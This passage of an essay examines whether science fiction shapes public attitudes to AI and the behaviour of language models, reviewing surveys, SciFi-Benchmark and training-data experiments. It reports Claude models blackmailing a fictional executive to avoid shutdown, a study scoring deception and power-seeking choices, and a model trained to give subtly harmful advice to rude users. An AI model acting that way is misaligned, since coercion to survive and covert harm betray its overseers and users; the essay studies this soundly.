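*Conditional Values* (2026), a comparison of many countries, found that the most consistent predictor of people's views of AI was whether they thought science and technology were beneficial in general. Even so, leaving this question out lowered the accuracy of the predictions by only about 0.02, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Someone who dislikes AI may therefore doubt technology in general and have no particular film in mind. But *Conditional Values* also treats autonomous action and delegated decisions as concerns that can set AI apart from earlier inventions, and a machine custodian raises both.

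### Whether fiction changes people's minds

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested fiction's effect on views of autonomous weapons, which can attack without a person making the decision, in 2018. According to their account at Good Authority, they asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half answered this question before giving their views on the weapons, so they had science fiction fresh in mind, and the other half answered it afterwards. They also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" made a difference.

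Neither the name nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they had answered the film questions first. Young and Carpenter call the effect among fans strong, but their account doesn't include a figure for its size.

As a rough estimate, if about half of Americans opposed the weapons, two groups of 500 could easily differ by six percentage points by chance, so a smaller effect of the reminder would have been hard to detect. If the most enthusiastic fans made up a tenth of the sample, each group would include only 50 of them, and chance could produce a gap of nearly 20 points. The result for fans needs testing in a larger sample before anyone relies on it.

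The fans also chose what they watched over the years, so films may have made them wary of autonomous weapons, or people who already thought about such things may have sought out the films. In some other American surveys, frequent viewers of science fiction view new technologies, including AI, more favourably than other people do. Carpenter had earlier studied the campaigners by interviewing them and attending their events. In *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, she notes that researchers rarely use such data to examine the link between science fiction and policy.

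There are good psychological reasons to expect fiction to affect people's views of AI. *Learning From Fiction* (2009) draws on psychological research to argue that fiction can influence which developments people expect and how much weight they give to different risks. Psychologists have also shown volunteers a whole film about a humanoid robot, and those viewers came away with a clearer idea of what humanoids are than people who watched something else. That finding doesn't show that the film changed their opinions about whether a robot should be allowed to restrict people for their own safety.

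Other experiments use factual descriptions instead of stories. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), Americans read facts about an AI called Corion, which varied in how autonomous or able to feel they made it seem, and then answered questions about harm and caution. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) compares people's views before and after they read articles, including a set about severe risks to society. These designs can isolate the effect of a description, but custodians and killer robots are both autonomous, so testing autonomy alone can't separate the effects of stories about one from stories about the other.

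No published study seems to have examined stories about benevolent custodians separately from other fiction about AI. Researchers know relatively little even about whether stories about AI in general influence the public, according to *Cross cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode et al., 2024).

The missing experiment would not be hard to design. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) proposes simulating future technologies and assigning people to different versions of them. Researchers could give each reader one of three stories, in which a household robot hides the knives, only warns about them, or attacks the family, and then ask whether a real AI should be able to block a risky choice. Detecting a ten-point difference between two versions would take roughly 400 readers per version. But one short story is little exposure compared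 with a lifetime of films, and Rahwan and colleagues admit that studies of imagined technologies face serious doubts about their validity.

### SciFi-Benchmark

Language models also learn from science fiction, since their training text includes it. Sermanet and colleagues tested whether such a model would approve of what the machines in the stories do. They asked Google's Gemini to recall important decisions by machines in 824 works, including 95 science books. Gemini then turned the decisions into 9,056 questions, each a first-person dilemma with the machine's actual choice and several alternatives as possible answers.

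Three human raters judged the answers to 51 of the questions, which came from six works including *WALL-E* and Asimov's "Runaround". The main results cover the 189 answers on which all three raters agreed. Only 21.2 per cent of the decisions in the stories matched the raters' judgment. Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, classified 79.4 per cent of the answers as the raters did, whereas guessing would get about half right. Its best score with a written list of rules to apply was 95.8 per cent.

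Adding rules changed Gemini's task from judging whether an answer was desirable to checking only whether it broke a rule, which may explain some of that improvement. The stories' low score is unsurprising, because a plot usually needs something to go wrong.

Asimov's Three Laws, after one round of automatic amendment, were among the lists that scored 95.8 per cent. The original Laws scored 91 per cent. These scores are surprisingly high for rules that cause so much trouble in fiction, probably because the questions were easy. All three raters could agree that a machine should not launch a nuclear attack or turn people into paperclips. The Laws cause most trouble in cases like a dangerous climb or a plate of sweets, where people disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and the main results leave out any answer on which the raters disagreed.

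Gemini also got some plots wrong. In *The Terminator*, the defence computer Skynet attacks people because it sees them as a threat to itself. In Gemini's version, it wants "to preserve life on this planet", which makes it a custodian rather like VIKI. Gemini and the raters both rejected Skynet's plan to launch missiles, but rejecting mass killing for a good cause doesn't show how they would judge a curfew.

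Sermanet and colleagues conclude that the common plot in which a machine misinterprets its instructions does not match modern AI. This conclusion is too strong, because a model can recognise that an act is wrong and still do it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which Anthropic's Claude models blackmailed a fictional executive over his affair to avoid being shut down. One model wrote that this could count as blackmail, then argued that it had to survive to keep serving American interests. Asimov's Machines similarly protect themselves so that they can keep serving humanity.

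### Stories in training data

Kutasov and colleagues think Claude's safety training covered conversations well but not tasks in which it acted by itself. In their view, Claude treated such a task as the opening of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in that story to do. They say it "most likely" learned those expectations from science fiction. The Next Web's headline, *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), leaves out the "most likely".

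The explanation fits a wider theory at Anthropic, which compares a language model to an actor who has learned many characters, real and fictional, from training text and now plays a helpful assistant. In its *Persona selection model*, the company worries that the role of an AI comes with "concerning baggage" such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

Kutasov and colleagues tried to counter what models may have learned from older science fiction by training them on new stories about admirable AIs and documents about the principles Claude is meant to follow. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. This is good evidence that the new material helped, but it does not show that science fiction caused the blackmail, because the experiment did not remove any older science fiction from the training data.

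In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did remove material, training small models from scratch on text that differed only in what it contained about AI. They asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios involving topics such as deception and power-seeking. The table gives the share of bad choices after the initial training and after the further training that turns a model into an assistant, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

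| Training text | Bad choices at first | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 34% |
| Most material about AI removed | 31% | 28% |
| Extra examples of AIs behaving badly | 51% | 21% |
| Extra examples of AIs behaving well | 9% | 9% |

Removing the material about AI clearly helped, but the filter took out factual writing as well as fiction, so nobody can tell how much of the harm came from stories. The strangest result is in the third row, where the model with extra bad examples did worse than the ordinary one at first but better in the end, possibly because it had learned to recognise the behaviour that the later training discouraged. When the researchers added the bad examples only towards the end of the initial training, the model stayed worse, at about 42 per cent.

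Tice and colleagues also tried fiction alone, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. The fiction worked much less well than documents that directly describe how an AI should behave. They suggest this was because most of a novel is plot and scenery, and because the documents were more like the test questions. Their models were also far smaller than Claude, which may partly explain why Kutasov and colleagues had more success with stories.

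*Story Imprinting* (2026) has the most suggestive result for custodians, although its stories contain no machines. Researchers trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 short stories about people asking for advice. In 100 of the stories, a helpful adviser responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. After training, the model did the same in 16 per cent of conversations with rude users, and never with polite ones. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9 per cent of conversations with rude users.

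The models also copied some characters more than others. When helpful characters had one odd habit, such as suddenly talking about bees, and dismissive characters had another, the assistant mostly picked up the habit of the helpful ones. *Story Imprinting* attributes this to the assistant's resemblance to the helpful characters, since it is also supposed to be helpful.

Williamson's humanoids are polite, tireless and devoted to the people they serve, so they resemble a chatbot much more closely than the Terminator does. If the same effect holds for fictional machines, a humanoid that politely takes away people's knives might influence a model more than a robot that shoots people. Stories like Williamson's must make up far less than 1.7 per cent of a large model's training data, so any effect could be tiny. Researchers could test this by training a model on stories about kind helpers who overrule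 people for their own good, then asking it for help planning a dangerous climb.
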